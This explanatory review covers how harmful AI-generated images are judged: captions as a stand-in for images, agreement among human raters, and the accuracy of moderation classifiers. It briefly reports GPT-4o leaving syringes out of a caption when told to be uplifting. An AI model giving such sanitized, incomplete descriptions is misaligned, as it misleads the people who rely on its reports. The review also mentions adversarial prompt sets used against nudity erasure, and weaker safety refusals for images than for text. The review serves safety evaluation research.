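The same benchmark roughly measures how often captions include unsupported details. For harmless videos, the researchers compared each caption with a description that people had corrected. These descriptions supported 82.3% of the events in UNIVID's captions and 95.2% of those in Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The unsupported events weren't necessarily all invented, since the corrected descriptions may have left things out too.

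An older study checked how well captions record text in pictures. Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Prose*, used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision to write PixelProse, a collection of more than 16 million captions for pictures from the web. They inspected 100 captions of pictures that contained text. The text was correct in 76 captions, wrong in 4 and missing from 20. The researchers had already discarded pictures with very small text, so captions in the full collection may be less accurate. Newer models probably read text better.

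A model that judges the image directly can also miss harm that comes from text in it. *KidsNanny* (2026) quotes the developers of ShieldGemma 2, an image-safety classifier, who warn that words can make a harmless-looking picture unsafe and that their classifier doesn't cover such cases. For these images, a caption that includes the words could be more useful than a classifier that ignores them.

### Captions that tone down the picture

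In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025) call one form of softened wording "sanitization". The Pinterest researchers gave GPT-4o a picture of used syringes and told it to use a positive, uplifting tone where possible. GPT-4o wrote a caption that urged people to keep their communities clean and didn't mention the syringes. Without that instruction, it described discarded bottles, used syringes and scattered rubbish.

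GPT-4o captioned the same picture both times, so it could evidently recognise the syringes. The instruction is probably why it left them out of the caption. But Herlihy and colleagues give only a few examples and no rates, and they didn't measure how the change affected a harm score.

A red team is unlikely to ask for uplifting captions, but it might reuse captions that someone else wrote for advertising or recommendations, without knowing what instructions the captioner was given. Herlihy and colleagues suspect that training a model to please human raters can have an effect similar to that of an instruction to be uplifting, but the syringe example tests only the instruction.

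Safety training can also soften captions. Many vision-language models use CLIP, the image-matching model that Moderator used as its second measure, to turn a picture into numbers that a language model can process. Poppi and colleagues trained a version called ShieldCLIP, which represents unsafe pictures much as it represents safe ones. They used it in LLaVA to caption 3,000 real images from three collections of unsafe material, and counted a caption as harmful if either of two language models flagged it.

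| Source of 1,000 unsafe images | Harmful captions, ordinary LLaVA | Harmful captions, LLaVA with ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet (nudity) | 58.6% | 12.5% |
| Web addresses of sexual images | 32.4% | 6.2% |
| SMID (a broader range of unsafe images) | 8.8% | 2.5% |

Poppi and colleagues want lower rates so that LLaVA's users read fewer harmful descriptions. But lower rates would be a serious problem for a red team that relies on captions to find unsafe images, because it would miss more of them. Every image in the test was supposed to be unsafe, so the share of flagged captions is also this caption proxy's recall, the share of unsafe images it catches. On the nudity images, the safer encoder would cut recall from 58.6% to 12.5%.

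The middle column may be more worrying, because recall is low even with the ordinary encoder. The text judges flagged fewer than one in ten captions of the SMID images. This may be partly because they were checking for harmful text. A sober description of a violent scene isn't necessarily harmful to read, so a judge could reasonably pass it. A judge asked whether the scene itself broke a policy might flag many more.

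The experiment also used real photographs rather than generated images. Its captioning test included no harmless pictures, so it can't show how often the captions would cause false alarms.

In one of the paper's milder examples, ordinary LLaVA reported a sink full of red liquid that appeared to be blood, and suggested that somebody had been injured. With ShieldCLIP, it described a sink full of water with a black spoon floating in it, and added that the sink was red and white. The second caption still includes the colour but has no hint of an injury. The first caption may not be accurate either, since LLaVA could have invented the injured person.

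PixelProse is an earlier example of captions that look safe. Singla and colleagues ran Detoxify, a program that detects toxic language, on their captions and on the text that originally accompanied the same pictures online. It flagged 0.13% of the new captions and 0.75% of the original text. The researchers conclude that the new captions are safer for training models, which seems fair.

The result is much weaker evidence about the pictures. These were the same in both cases, so the nearly sixfold difference comes entirely from the text. The original text may have contained insults unrelated to the pictures, or the new captions may have toned down what unpleasant pictures showed. Singla and colleagues didn't compare the scores with ratings of the pictures, so we can't tell whether either happened. The image collections had also been filtered to remove sexual material, so a low rate is unsurprising.

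### Where captions work well

The best evidence in favour of captions comes from a different task. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, studied models that receive a blank or unrelated image but answer as if it were the right one. GPT-5.5 judged whether each answer made this mistake, using a caption of at most twelve words instead of the image.

The researchers checked this shortcut by judging 12,000 answers again with the images attached. The verdict stayed the same for 97.9%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.951, where 1 is perfect agreement.

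The comparison is well designed because the judge and its questions stayed the same. But the task was easy to do from a caption. The judge mostly needed to know the picture's subject, such as a chest X-ray or a street sign, whereas a harm verdict often depends on a detail.

A third of the images were also blank, and these all had the same correct caption. Without them, agreement was slightly lower, at about 96.9%. Agreement was lowest, at 95.5%, when the wrong image came from the same field as the right one. These cases are the most relevant to harm scoring because the two images might differ only in their details.

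When the two methods disagreed, the judge more often found a mistake only with the caption (162 cases) than only with the image (93). The overall rate was still similar, at 32.2% with captions and 31.6% with images, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Two methods can therefore give nearly the same rate while differing on many individual images.

The two versions can agree and still both be wrong. People labelled 420 answers from a related set, and kappa between their labels and the caption-based verdicts was only 0.628. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that their judge reports too many mistakes.

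UNIVID shows that captions can be useful in a working moderation system. ByteDance runs it on the full traffic of a global video platform. In simulated tests, the new system reduced the share of violations that went undetected, weighted by views, from 0.255% to 0.146%. It also reduced wrongful enforcement.

The first filter combines the captions with on-screen text, titles and other signals, and the model that makes the main decision also receives frames from the video. The improvement therefore doesn't show how well a judge would do with captions alone.

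On their own, UNIVID's captions mentioned only 54.3% of the events that broke a policy, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.1%. The benchmark measures this by splitting the corrected description of each video into separate events and checking which ones the caption mentions. GPT-4.1's captions mentioned 36.1% of the policy-breaking events, partly because refusals left 12.9% of its captions empty. A tester should record an empty caption as missing rather than harmless.

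Training for the task helps. Captions from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, which has a similar design but was not trained on ByteDance's moderation data, included only 13.0% of the violating events.

Missing an event also isn't the same as missing a video. Suppose a video contains two violating events, and the caption has an independent 54.3% chance of mentioning each. The chance that it mentions at least one is

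$$1-(1-0.543)^2\approx0.79.$$

A still image with one harmful detail gives the captioner only one chance.

### Different judges and different captioners

A good caption helps little if the text judge is unreliable. Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, tested several ways of checking claims about an animated film. In one, a vision-language model captioned a frame without seeing the claim, and a small language model (three billion parameters) then decided whether the caption supported the claim.

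The small model rejected all 40 claims when given strict instructions and none when given softer ones. Under the strict instructions, it rejected a claim about a squirrel because the caption said "squirrel character". Neither version was useful, because the set contained both true and false claims. Kumar changed only the wording of the judge's instructions, so the captions can't explain the difference.

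The same study found some evidence in favor of captions. A vision-language model that was given the frame and the claim together accepted all 40 claims, usually repeating the claim as its reason. The best version kept the captions and replaced the language model with one trained to decide whether one statement follows from another. It accepted all 19 claims that answered factual questions and rejected 11 of the 14 that answered questions with a false premise. The other three turned out to be true.

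Kumar used one film, twelve questions and small models, and the claims weren't about harm. A large current model may vary much less. But the results swung from none to all depending on the wording, which is a good reason to try several wordings before trusting any text judge.

Another advantage of Kumar's final judge is that it can label a claim neutral when the caption neither supports nor contradicts it. If the caption says "a cake with candles" and the claim is that the candles are lit, neutral is the correct label. A tester could send such cases to a judge that takes the image as input, instead of forcing a verdict from the caption.

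The choice of captioner matters too. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev, a model that reads text and returns a decision with a probability. They used about 3,700 posts from the social network Bluesky, about 30% of them unsafe. Jev read the text of each post and a neutral caption of any pictures or other media. They repeated the test with three captioners.

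| Captioner | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 82.1% | 75.8% |

MiniCPM's captions raised recall by more than nine percentage points without lowering precision, so they didn't just make Jev flag posts indiscriminately. From these figures, a tester using Qwen's captions would report that 29.3% of the posts were unsafe, while one using MiniCPM's would report 32.4%. The sets of posts weren't identical, but their sizes differed by at most 16 posts, which can hardly explain the gap.

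The effect could be larger in a test of images alone, since Jev could also read each post's own text, which was the same for every captioner. Giving Jev five similar posts with their correct labels reduced the difference in recall between Qwen's and MiniCPM's captions to 4.5 percentage points. Mazzoni and Failla didn't test Jev with the images themselves, so their results can't show how much even the best captions lose.

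### The missing comparison

A literature search found no study that scores the same generated images for harm both from their captions and from the images themselves, and the closest results measure something else.

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) showed models the same toxic content as text and as images. For pornographic content, Qwen-VL-Chat blocked 70.6% of the text versions but only 4.2% of the images. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) cites other work that found a persistent gap between how well vision-language models identify unsafe concepts in text and in images. This supports the idea that captioning an image can help a model react to harmful content in it. But refusing a request is a different task from rating harm, and Qwen-VL-Chat is now old.

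The data behind ShieldCLIP give a rough idea of how often a text and its picture differ in safety. A language model wrote the texts, and text-to-image models made a picture from each. The text and image received different automatic safety labels in 38.9% of the pairs. Of all pairs, 30.5% had unsafe text with a safe image, and 8.4% had safe text with an unsafe image.

The true figure is probably lower. In a check of 1,000 pairs, people agreed with 86% of the text labels and 81% of the image labels. Suppose that the people were right, that the labelling errors were independent, and that every text truly matched its image in safety. Labelling errors alone would still make the two labels differ in

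$$0.86\times0.19+0.14\times0.81\approx0.28$$

of the pairs. These texts also existed before the pictures. A caption describes the finished picture, so it should match more closely.

A direct comparison would need a set of harmful and harmless generated images and a written definition of harm. One vision-language model could judge every case with the same instructions, so that only its input changed.

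| Who judges | What they see | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| People | The image | The correct label |
| The model | The image | How well the model does without a caption |
| The model | An automatic caption | How much the caption changes the result |
| The model | A careful caption written by a person | Whether better captions would help |
| People | The automatic caption | Whether the caption contains enough information for a good judge |

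If people also fail with the automatic captions, a better text judge won't solve the problem. If the model does well with careful human captions, the captioner needs improvement. The test should include several captioners and several wordings of the judge's instructions, because these changed the results so much for Jev and for Kumar's small judge.

The 1,500 images that people rated for Giakoumoglou and colleagues would be a good starting point. The graded ratings could also show how much information about the degree of harm the captions lose. Researchers would still need to add pictures from ordinary prompts to measure false alarms properly.

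The analysis should compare verdicts image by image. Among $n$ harmful images, let $b$ be the number that the judge flags only when it sees the image, and $c$ the number that it flags only from the caption. The difference in recall and its approximate standard error are

$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(d)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 harmful images, $b=120$ and $c=60$, seeing the image raises recall by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 8.6. With 100 images and the same proportions, the interval is about −2 to 14, which is too wide to tell which method is better. A reliable result for a single category, such as hate or self-harm, would need roughly 1,000 harmful images in that category.

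## How far do people agree on which images are harmful?

Researchers test automatic judges against labels from people, but people also disagree with each other. How much they disagree depends on the images, who the raters are, and how the researchers set up the task.

### From votes to a label

A researcher has to decide what to ask, which answers to allow, how many people to ask and how to combine their votes. A bakery employee applies a rule when asked "Does this picture break our rule against lit candles?" but gives a personal opinion when asked "Does this picture bother you?", so two careful employees could answer the second question differently without either making a mistake.

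The method of combining votes can also change the label. Suppose five bakery employees rate how clearly a picture shows lit candles, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (unmistakably), and their ratings are 0, 0, 0, 3 and 3. The most common rating is 0. The mean is 1.2, which rounds to 1, a rating nobody gave. A cautious bakery might use the highest, 3. None of these labels shows that the employees were split.

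*AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful images with human-like animal characters, used majority voting. Two people labelled each image as hateful or not, and they agreed on 96.0% of the images. A third person labelled the rest and judged 66.2% of them hateful. Most disputes were about ambiguous details, such as colours or clothing, and explicit props such as a noose rarely caused any. The final labels are of the same kind for disputed and undisputed images.

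### Agreement beyond chance

High agreement can be partly due to chance. If hateful images are rare, two people who label almost every image harmless will agree on nearly all of them, even without looking closely. The kappa statistic corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two employees, Anna and Ben, each label the same 100 pictures.

| | Ben: lit | Ben: not lit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
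| Anna: lit | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Anna: not lit | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 pictures, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.80. If each of them had handed out 30 "lit" labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 58 pictures:

$$p_e=0.3\times0.3+0.7\times0.7=0.58.$$

Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

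$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.58}{1-0.58}\approx0.52.$$

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa is a version that handles more than two raters. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) gives the usual names for its values, with 0.41 to 0.60 called moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. These names are only conventions, and a "substantial" kappa doesn't guarantee that the labels are good enough for a particular test.

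Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. Suppose Anna and Ben each call only 10 of 100 pictures lit, and never the same ones. They agree on the other 80, but we would expect them to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is about −0.11. A low score seems fair, since they never agreed that a candle was lit.

In other cases a low kappa can be misleading. In *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a safety benchmark about Korean culture, pairs of raters agreed on 73.9% of their harmfulness judgements, but kappa was only 0.26 because most answers fell into the same category. Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.60. It's useful to report the plain percentage alongside kappa.

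### Eight raters and 1,500 images

Giakoumoglou and colleagues had eight people rate 1,500 images, and the ratings also show how agreement differs between types of harm. The raters, five men and three women, knew that all the images were AI-generated. Each image received at least four votes. The raters scored each image for all five types of harm, whatever its prompt had asked for, and the researchers based each label on the mean vote.

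The instructions told raters to consider how graphic an image was and whether it seemed to depict or promote the harm deliberately. An image was "mild" if its link to the harm needed some interpretation, "moderate" if the harm was clearly present, and "extreme" if the image was very likely to distress a viewer.

In the table below, kappa covers all 1,500 images. The other columns cover only the roughly 250 images made from prompts for that type of harm.

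| Type of harm | Kappa | Harmful, if mild cases count | Harmful, if mild cases don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 0.85 | 89.2% | 85.2% |
| Sexual content | 0.85 | 47.6% | 38.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 34.5% | 22.9% |
| Stereotypes | 0.62 | 43.6% | 32.0% |
| Hate speech | 0.61 | 46.0% | 27.6% |

The result for self-harm is better than it may look. Only about 6% of the images showed any self-harm, so raters judging only yes or no would have agreed on about 88% of images by chance.

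Agreement was lower for stereotypes and hate speech, which often depend on context. One disputed image showed a rally with British flags. Some raters may have thought the scene suggested hostility to outsiders, though a flag alone isn't hateful. Kharlapenko and colleagues found even less agreement about hate in images from OpenAI's DALL·E 3, with a kappa of 0.24.

All eight raters had a Greek cultural background. Giakoumoglou and colleagues argue that explicit content is unambiguous enough for such a group to label reliably. This is plausible for nudity and gore, but less so for hate speech and stereotypes, as the researchers partly acknowledge. If an image contained a hate symbol that is well known in Brazil but not in Greece, all eight might call it harmless, and their shared mistake would raise kappa.

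### Where to draw the line

The choice of cut-off matters much less for gore than for hate speech, because few of the gore images were mild cases.

Counting mild cases as harmful changes which type of prompt looks more dangerous. Hate prompts succeed slightly more often than stereotype prompts when mild cases count (46.0% against 43.6%), but less often when they don't (27.6% against 32.0%). Excluding mild cases has a larger effect on the rate of hate speech in images made from stereotype prompts, which falls from 34.1% to 10.4%.

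The cut-off for counting an image as harmful also affects how well automatic judges appear to work. When mild cases no longer count, the recall of OpenAI's moderation service for sexual content rises from 30.4% to 44.4%, although its outputs are the same.

Neither cut-off is obviously right. The instructions list coded symbols and gestures as examples of mild hate speech, and a specialist in extremism might consider these the most important images to catch. But the mild level also includes images whose connection to hate could be a coincidence. Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe both cut-offs as "conservative" in different parts of the paper, so it's clearer to say which levels count as harmful than to use that word.

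### How ratings differ between groups

The most detailed study of differences between raters is *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), which presents the DIVE dataset. The study recruited 637 people from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 generated images with their prompts, and rated from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

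| Raters | Mean harm to themselves | Mean harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Generation X (44 and over) | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Millennials (28–43) | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Generation Z (18–27) | 0.97 | 1.28 |

Women gave higher scores than men, and Black raters gave higher scores than White raters. The wording of the question mattered at least as much as gender. Men's mean score rose by 0.39 when the question was about other people instead of the rater, while the gap between men and women was 0.23 when the question was about the rater.

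Age made almost no difference overall. Rastogi and colleagues report a statistically significant result, but the probability that a Generation Z rater gave a higher personal score than a Generation X rater was 0.503, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters.

In the same ratings, the gap between people's personal scores and the scores they gave on behalf of others was smaller for women than for men. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, tested whether this might be because many of the sexual images showed women. They removed 350 sexual and gender-related images, and the difference between men and women hardly changed.

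To see whether such differences would affect a typical safety test, Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels of raters. They repeatedly drew five ratings of an image from one group and five from everyone else, then compared the verdicts. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each typically flagged for bias 24 to 28 images that the other panel passed. The dataset has 450 images in the bias category, so the choice of panel could change the label on about one in eighteen.

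Most of the disagreement, though, was between individuals rather than between groups. Women agreed with each other only about 4% more than they agreed with men. Young Black raters were an exception, agreeing with each other nearly 40% more than with everyone else. A tester who recruits one person from each group therefore can't assume that person's ratings will match the rest of the group's. DIVE has only about one rating per image from each of its 30 groups, so it can show patterns across many images but not what a group thinks of a particular one.

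### Why the overall agreement was so low

Across all of DIVE's raters, agreement was only 0.24 on a measure similar to kappa. Rastogi and colleagues asked for personal opinions and deliberately chose images that had divided earlier raters. Giakoumoglou and colleagues gave detailed instructions, and most of their images came from prompts for other types of harm, which produced many easy cases. Because of these differences, DIVE's lower figure doesn't mean that the Greek raters were more careful.

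The selection also affects a result from an earlier report on the same data. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) found that a quarter of the images were safe according to most of the raters trained in safety policy but unsafe according to the diverse raters. This could mean that safety policies overlook harms that ordinary people notice, especially bias, where the disagreement was greatest.

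But the trained raters' votes had helped decide which images went into the study. A majority of these raters had called about 53% of the images in the source collection unsafe, compared with 24% of the 1,000 selected for the study. The study therefore contains unusually many images that trained raters had passed but someone else had considered unsafe. The quarter is useful evidence that such images exist, but a poor estimate of how common they are.

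All of DIVE's raters lived in the United States or Britain, so its ethnic groups don't represent the views of people in other countries. *Back to the Communities* (2025) had people from several countries assess images of their own cultures. Ugandan raters thought that stereotyped images could harm tourism, while Swiss raters thought the opposite. Raters from the same country also differed. The only Swiss German in the Swiss group gave lower scores to images that presented Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss.

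Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) argue in *CuRSE-Bench* that a single label for harm reflects the viewpoint of whoever supplied it. Twenty-six participants from six world regions confirmed that ordinary-looking scenes in the benchmark would be harmful in their own region.

### What raters react to

DIVE's raters also left 5,372 comments, which show that some of them were judging more than harmful content. Wang, Díaz and colleagues found that people often described distorted faces as disturbing, and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain. These reactions are reasonable, but they can make a model's drawing mistakes look like safety failures. A third of the raters left no comments, so the comments aren't a balanced sample of opinion.

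Some raters judged the prompt as well, despite instructions to focus on the image. One wrote that the image was harmless but the prompt definitely wasn't. A red team could avoid this by hiding the prompt, but then raters may lack the context to recognise some kinds of harm. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), raters with a background in AI safety reached an average kappa of 0.74 on content that was harmful in itself. For malicious edits to existing images, kappa was only 0.63, because raters couldn't always tell from the edited image alone what the edit was meant to do.

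### Tighten the rules or keep the disagreement

Researchers can respond to disagreement by tightening the definition until raters agree, or by treating the range of opinions as part of the result. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches prescriptive and descriptive. To compare the two, they had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

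| What the group received | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking raters for their opinions. Image tests that give raters a one-line definition may therefore be wrong to assume that everyone will apply the same standard. The experiment used text, and detailed guidelines may help less with images because raters also have to work out what they are looking at.

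The main argument for giving raters stricter rules is that a provider has to enforce one policy. If a bakery forbids pictures of lit candles, a tester needs to know whether a picture shows one rather than whether customers mind. Disagreement then usually means a rater made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and the researchers can fix either. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the standard and object to it.

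But raters can agree closely even when the rule they apply isn't sensible. With the "hibiscus" definition of harm, for example, they would reach an almost perfect kappa. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing a rule can exclude minority views if the people affected have no part in the choice. No guidelines cover every case, so raters still need to use their own judgement.

Keeping a record of disagreement matters most when a minority of raters knows something that the majority doesn't. If only one rater in five recognises a coded insult, a majority vote records the image as harmless. A provider could use the full set of votes to see which images to investigate and which parts of its policy people dispute.

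Collecting a representative range of opinions is expensive, because it can require dozens or hundreds of raters per image. It also makes mistakes harder to spot, because a lone vote for "harmful" might come from the only person who recognised the insult or from someone who clicked the wrong button. Written explanations from raters would help distinguish these cases.

Detailed guidelines work better for a red team that tests whether a product follows its own policy, while a range of opinions is more useful to a provider that is still deciding what the policy should forbid. In both cases, researchers can publish the individual votes so that others can combine them differently.

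Readers could also use the votes to work out how much the disputes matter. In *AnimalFarm*, the first two raters disagreed on only 141 of the 7,956 images made from text prompts. Counting all 141 as hateful, rather than none, would raise the overall rate by less than two percentage points. In a set like DIVE, where more than half of the images had clearly divided earlier raters, the same choice could change the rate greatly.

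## How accurate are classifiers and vision-language judges that see the image?

A tester can measure an automatic judge's accuracy by checking how often it matches human labels. Leng and colleagues had two people label 400 randomly chosen generated images as safe or unsafe and settle disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker matched the final labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier from an earlier project called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation service on 89.2%.

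With 400 images, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points, so the order of the three tools isn't luck. But a single agreement figure doesn't separate false alarms from misses or account for what each tool is meant to detect. The Stable Diffusion checker looks for sexual content, while people could also call an image unsafe because it was violent or hateful, so its score is low partly because it checks for fewer kinds of harm.

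### How the judges work

NudeNet detects body parts in an image and returns a label and a confidence score for each one. The tester decides which labels count as nudity and how high the confidence has to be. A comparable program for finding lit candles would look for flames. It would find most lit candles, but it would also react to a gas stove in the background.

Other classifiers use CLIP to turn the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures with similar content. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how Q16 compares this embedding with two reference embeddings, one for morally positive content and one for morally negative. Q16's developers found these references by training on real photographs. Stable Diffusion's checker instead compares the picture with 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "porn". These classifiers are fast, but a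 tester can't change their definition of harm by editing a sentence.

Developers have also trained vision-language models for moderation. LlavaGuard rates an image as safe or unsafe and assigns it to one of nine categories. Google's ShieldGemma 2 outputs "yes" or "no" for whether an image breaks a given policy, and the probability of "yes" serves as the score. These models process the whole scene, so they needn't rate an image as unsafe because a clothed person has bare shoulders.

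Commercial services such as OpenAI's moderation service and Amazon Rekognition return a score or label for each category of harm. Testers have no access to the underlying model, which the company can replace between experiments.

Finally, a tester can give a general vision-language model an image and a written question. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, asked GPT-4o for the probability that an image showed nudity, and asked LLaVA-1.5 for a yes or no. Only GPT-4o's question mentioned exposed buttocks, so the two models could give different answers about the same image even if both identified its contents correctly.

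Even small changes to the question can affect a model's score. When Qu and colleagues told GPT-4V only to classify images as safe or unsafe, it scored 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 and 0.71 with two prompts that included definitions of the harms.

### UnsafeBench and the move to generated images

In 2024, many of the classifiers that researchers used on generated images had been trained on real photographs, and it was unclear how well they worked on generated ones. Qu and colleagues collected 12,932 images from LAION-5B and from Lexica, a public gallery of AI-generated pictures. They discarded images they couldn't classify, such as blurry ones. Of the 10,146 that remained, 4,048 were unsafe.

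They measured eight classifiers by the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A classifier needs both to be high to get a good score. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, for example, F1 is only 0.18. These are the results for sexual content, the category that most of the classifiers covered:

| Classifier | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
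| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| Unsafe Diffusion's classifier | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |

LAION's detector and NudeNet were trained on real images and did worse on generated ones. Unsafe Diffusion's classifier was trained only on generated images and did better on them. LLaVA is an exception to this pattern, because it also did much better on generated images but without such training. Averaged over all categories, three of the eight classifiers did better on generated images. F1 also depends on the share of images that are unsafe, which can differ between the two sources, so the smaller gaps in the table don't mean much.

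Many of the errors seemed to occur because generated images showed nudity or violence in the style of a painting or combined several small pictures in a grid. To test this, the researchers took real unsafe images that the classifiers had caught, gave them an oil-painting look of varying strength, and separately rearranged them into grids. After removing altered images whose content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variants. Three classifiers trained on real images generally missed more variants as the painting effect grew stronger or the grid got larger.

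The sample is small, but each variant kept the harmful content of its original, so the change in style or layout probably caused the misses. Qu and colleagues counted painted nudes as unsafe, though they acknowledge that the question is open. A provider that allows artistic nudity would count some of these "misses" as correct.

GPT-4V had the best overall F1 score, 0.709. Researchers often count an image as harmful if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it, and this method scored 0.665 on the categories the pair covers. At the time, GPT-4V needed about 50 minutes and $20 to judge 1,000 images, which helps explain why researchers kept using the older pair.

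Q16 and GPT-4V were the two best judges of hateful images. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, since the annotators agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.47).

The models in UnsafeBench are old, and a current general vision-language model would probably do better. But none of the newer comparisons below includes one of the strongest current models, so they can't show how much better.

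### Precision and recall by type of harm

More recently, Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran three moderation tools on their 1,500 human-rated images. Each tool flagged an image if its score reached 0.5, and images that people rated as even mildly harmful counted as harmful. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Type of harm | OpenAI moderation | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
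| Violence and gore | 93.4% / 68.6% | 93.7% / 63.4% | 59.3% / 37.2% |
| Sexual content | 98.2% / 30.4% | 64.7% / 70.7% | 10.0% / 20.1% |
| Self-harm | 93.3% / 14.9% | 17.5% / 64.9% | 9.4% / 58.5% |
| Hate speech | 3.5% / 4.3% | 100.0% / 6.8% | 22.4% / 56.0% |
| Stereotypes | 5.2% / 8.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 9.9% / 31.7% |

The choice of tool can greatly change the reported rate of harm. People found self-harm in about 6% of all the images. Based on the precision and recall in the table, a tester would report about 1% with OpenAI's service, about 23% with Rekognition, and about 39% with ShieldGemma 2.

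OpenAI's low recall for self-harm is mostly due to the cut-off. The service scores a randomly chosen image with self-harm higher than a randomly chosen image without it about 95% of the time (this probability is called the AUC), but most images with self-harm score below the 0.5 cut-off. Sexual content shows the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.92.

A tester could choose a lower cut-off using one set of labelled images and check it on another. This would help much less with Rekognition and ShieldGemma 2, whose AUCs for self-harm are 0.71 and 0.68. Their scores for images with and without self-harm overlap, so any cut-off that catches most of the self-harm will also flag many images without it.

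For stereotypes, all three tools have AUCs between 0.46 and 0.49, about the same as random guessing, so changing the cut-off would not help. This is partly because two of the tools, OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma 2, have no category for hate speech or stereotypes, so the researchers used each one's highest score in any category. The result is a reason not to treat a general "unsafe" score as covering every harm, but it isn't much evidence of how well the tools perform the tasks they were built for.

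Only 10% of the images that ShieldGemma 2 flagged for sexual content contained any, compared with about 12% of all the images, so flagging images at random would have been slightly more precise. ShieldGemma 2 is designed to find explicit images, so a result this poor may be due to how the researchers ran it.

A judge can also be better at finding harm in one model's images than in another's. The next table covers images made from prompts for gore. People rated 50 images per model, while the two services scored the full collection.

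| Image model | People | Rekognition | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 98.0% | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 96.0% | 75.5% | 76.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 94.0% | 68.9% | 53.8% |
| AbsoluteReality | 84.0% | 60.9% | 19.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74.0% | 56.3% | 57.6% |

In these figures, the two services rank the models differently, although Giakoumoglou and colleagues write that they rank them alike. Rekognition's order matches the people's exactly. OpenAI's service puts Stable Diffusion XL second for violence, but people found violence in its images least often. Even though it misorders the models, OpenAI's service is better than Rekognition at separating violent from non-violent pictures over the 1,500 labelled images, with an AUC of 0.94 against 0.81.

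The researchers treat the share of images flagged by a high-precision tool as a lower bound on the true rate. This is reasonable if the tool's precision holds for each model, but the gap between the lower bound and the true rate may be much larger for some models than for others.

### What a nudity detector mistakes for nudity

Researchers still often use NudeNet to judge concept erasure, which means changing a model so that it can no longer draw something. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) erased nudity by retraining only the part of the model that processes the prompt. When they tried the method on FLUX.1-dev, NudeNet still flagged 48.10% of images from one set of adversarial prompts.

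The researchers looked at images the detector had flagged and found people wearing clothes. The detector had reacted to skin on the upper chest, midriff and shoulders. The researchers then scored the same images with LlavaGuard, counting an image only if the model rated it unsafe for sexual content or nudity.

| Prompt set | Version of FLUX.1-dev | NudeNet | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | Original | 72.15% | 46.84% |
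| Ring-A-Bell | After erasure | 48.10% | 16.46% |
| MMA | Original | 67.90% | 11.50% |
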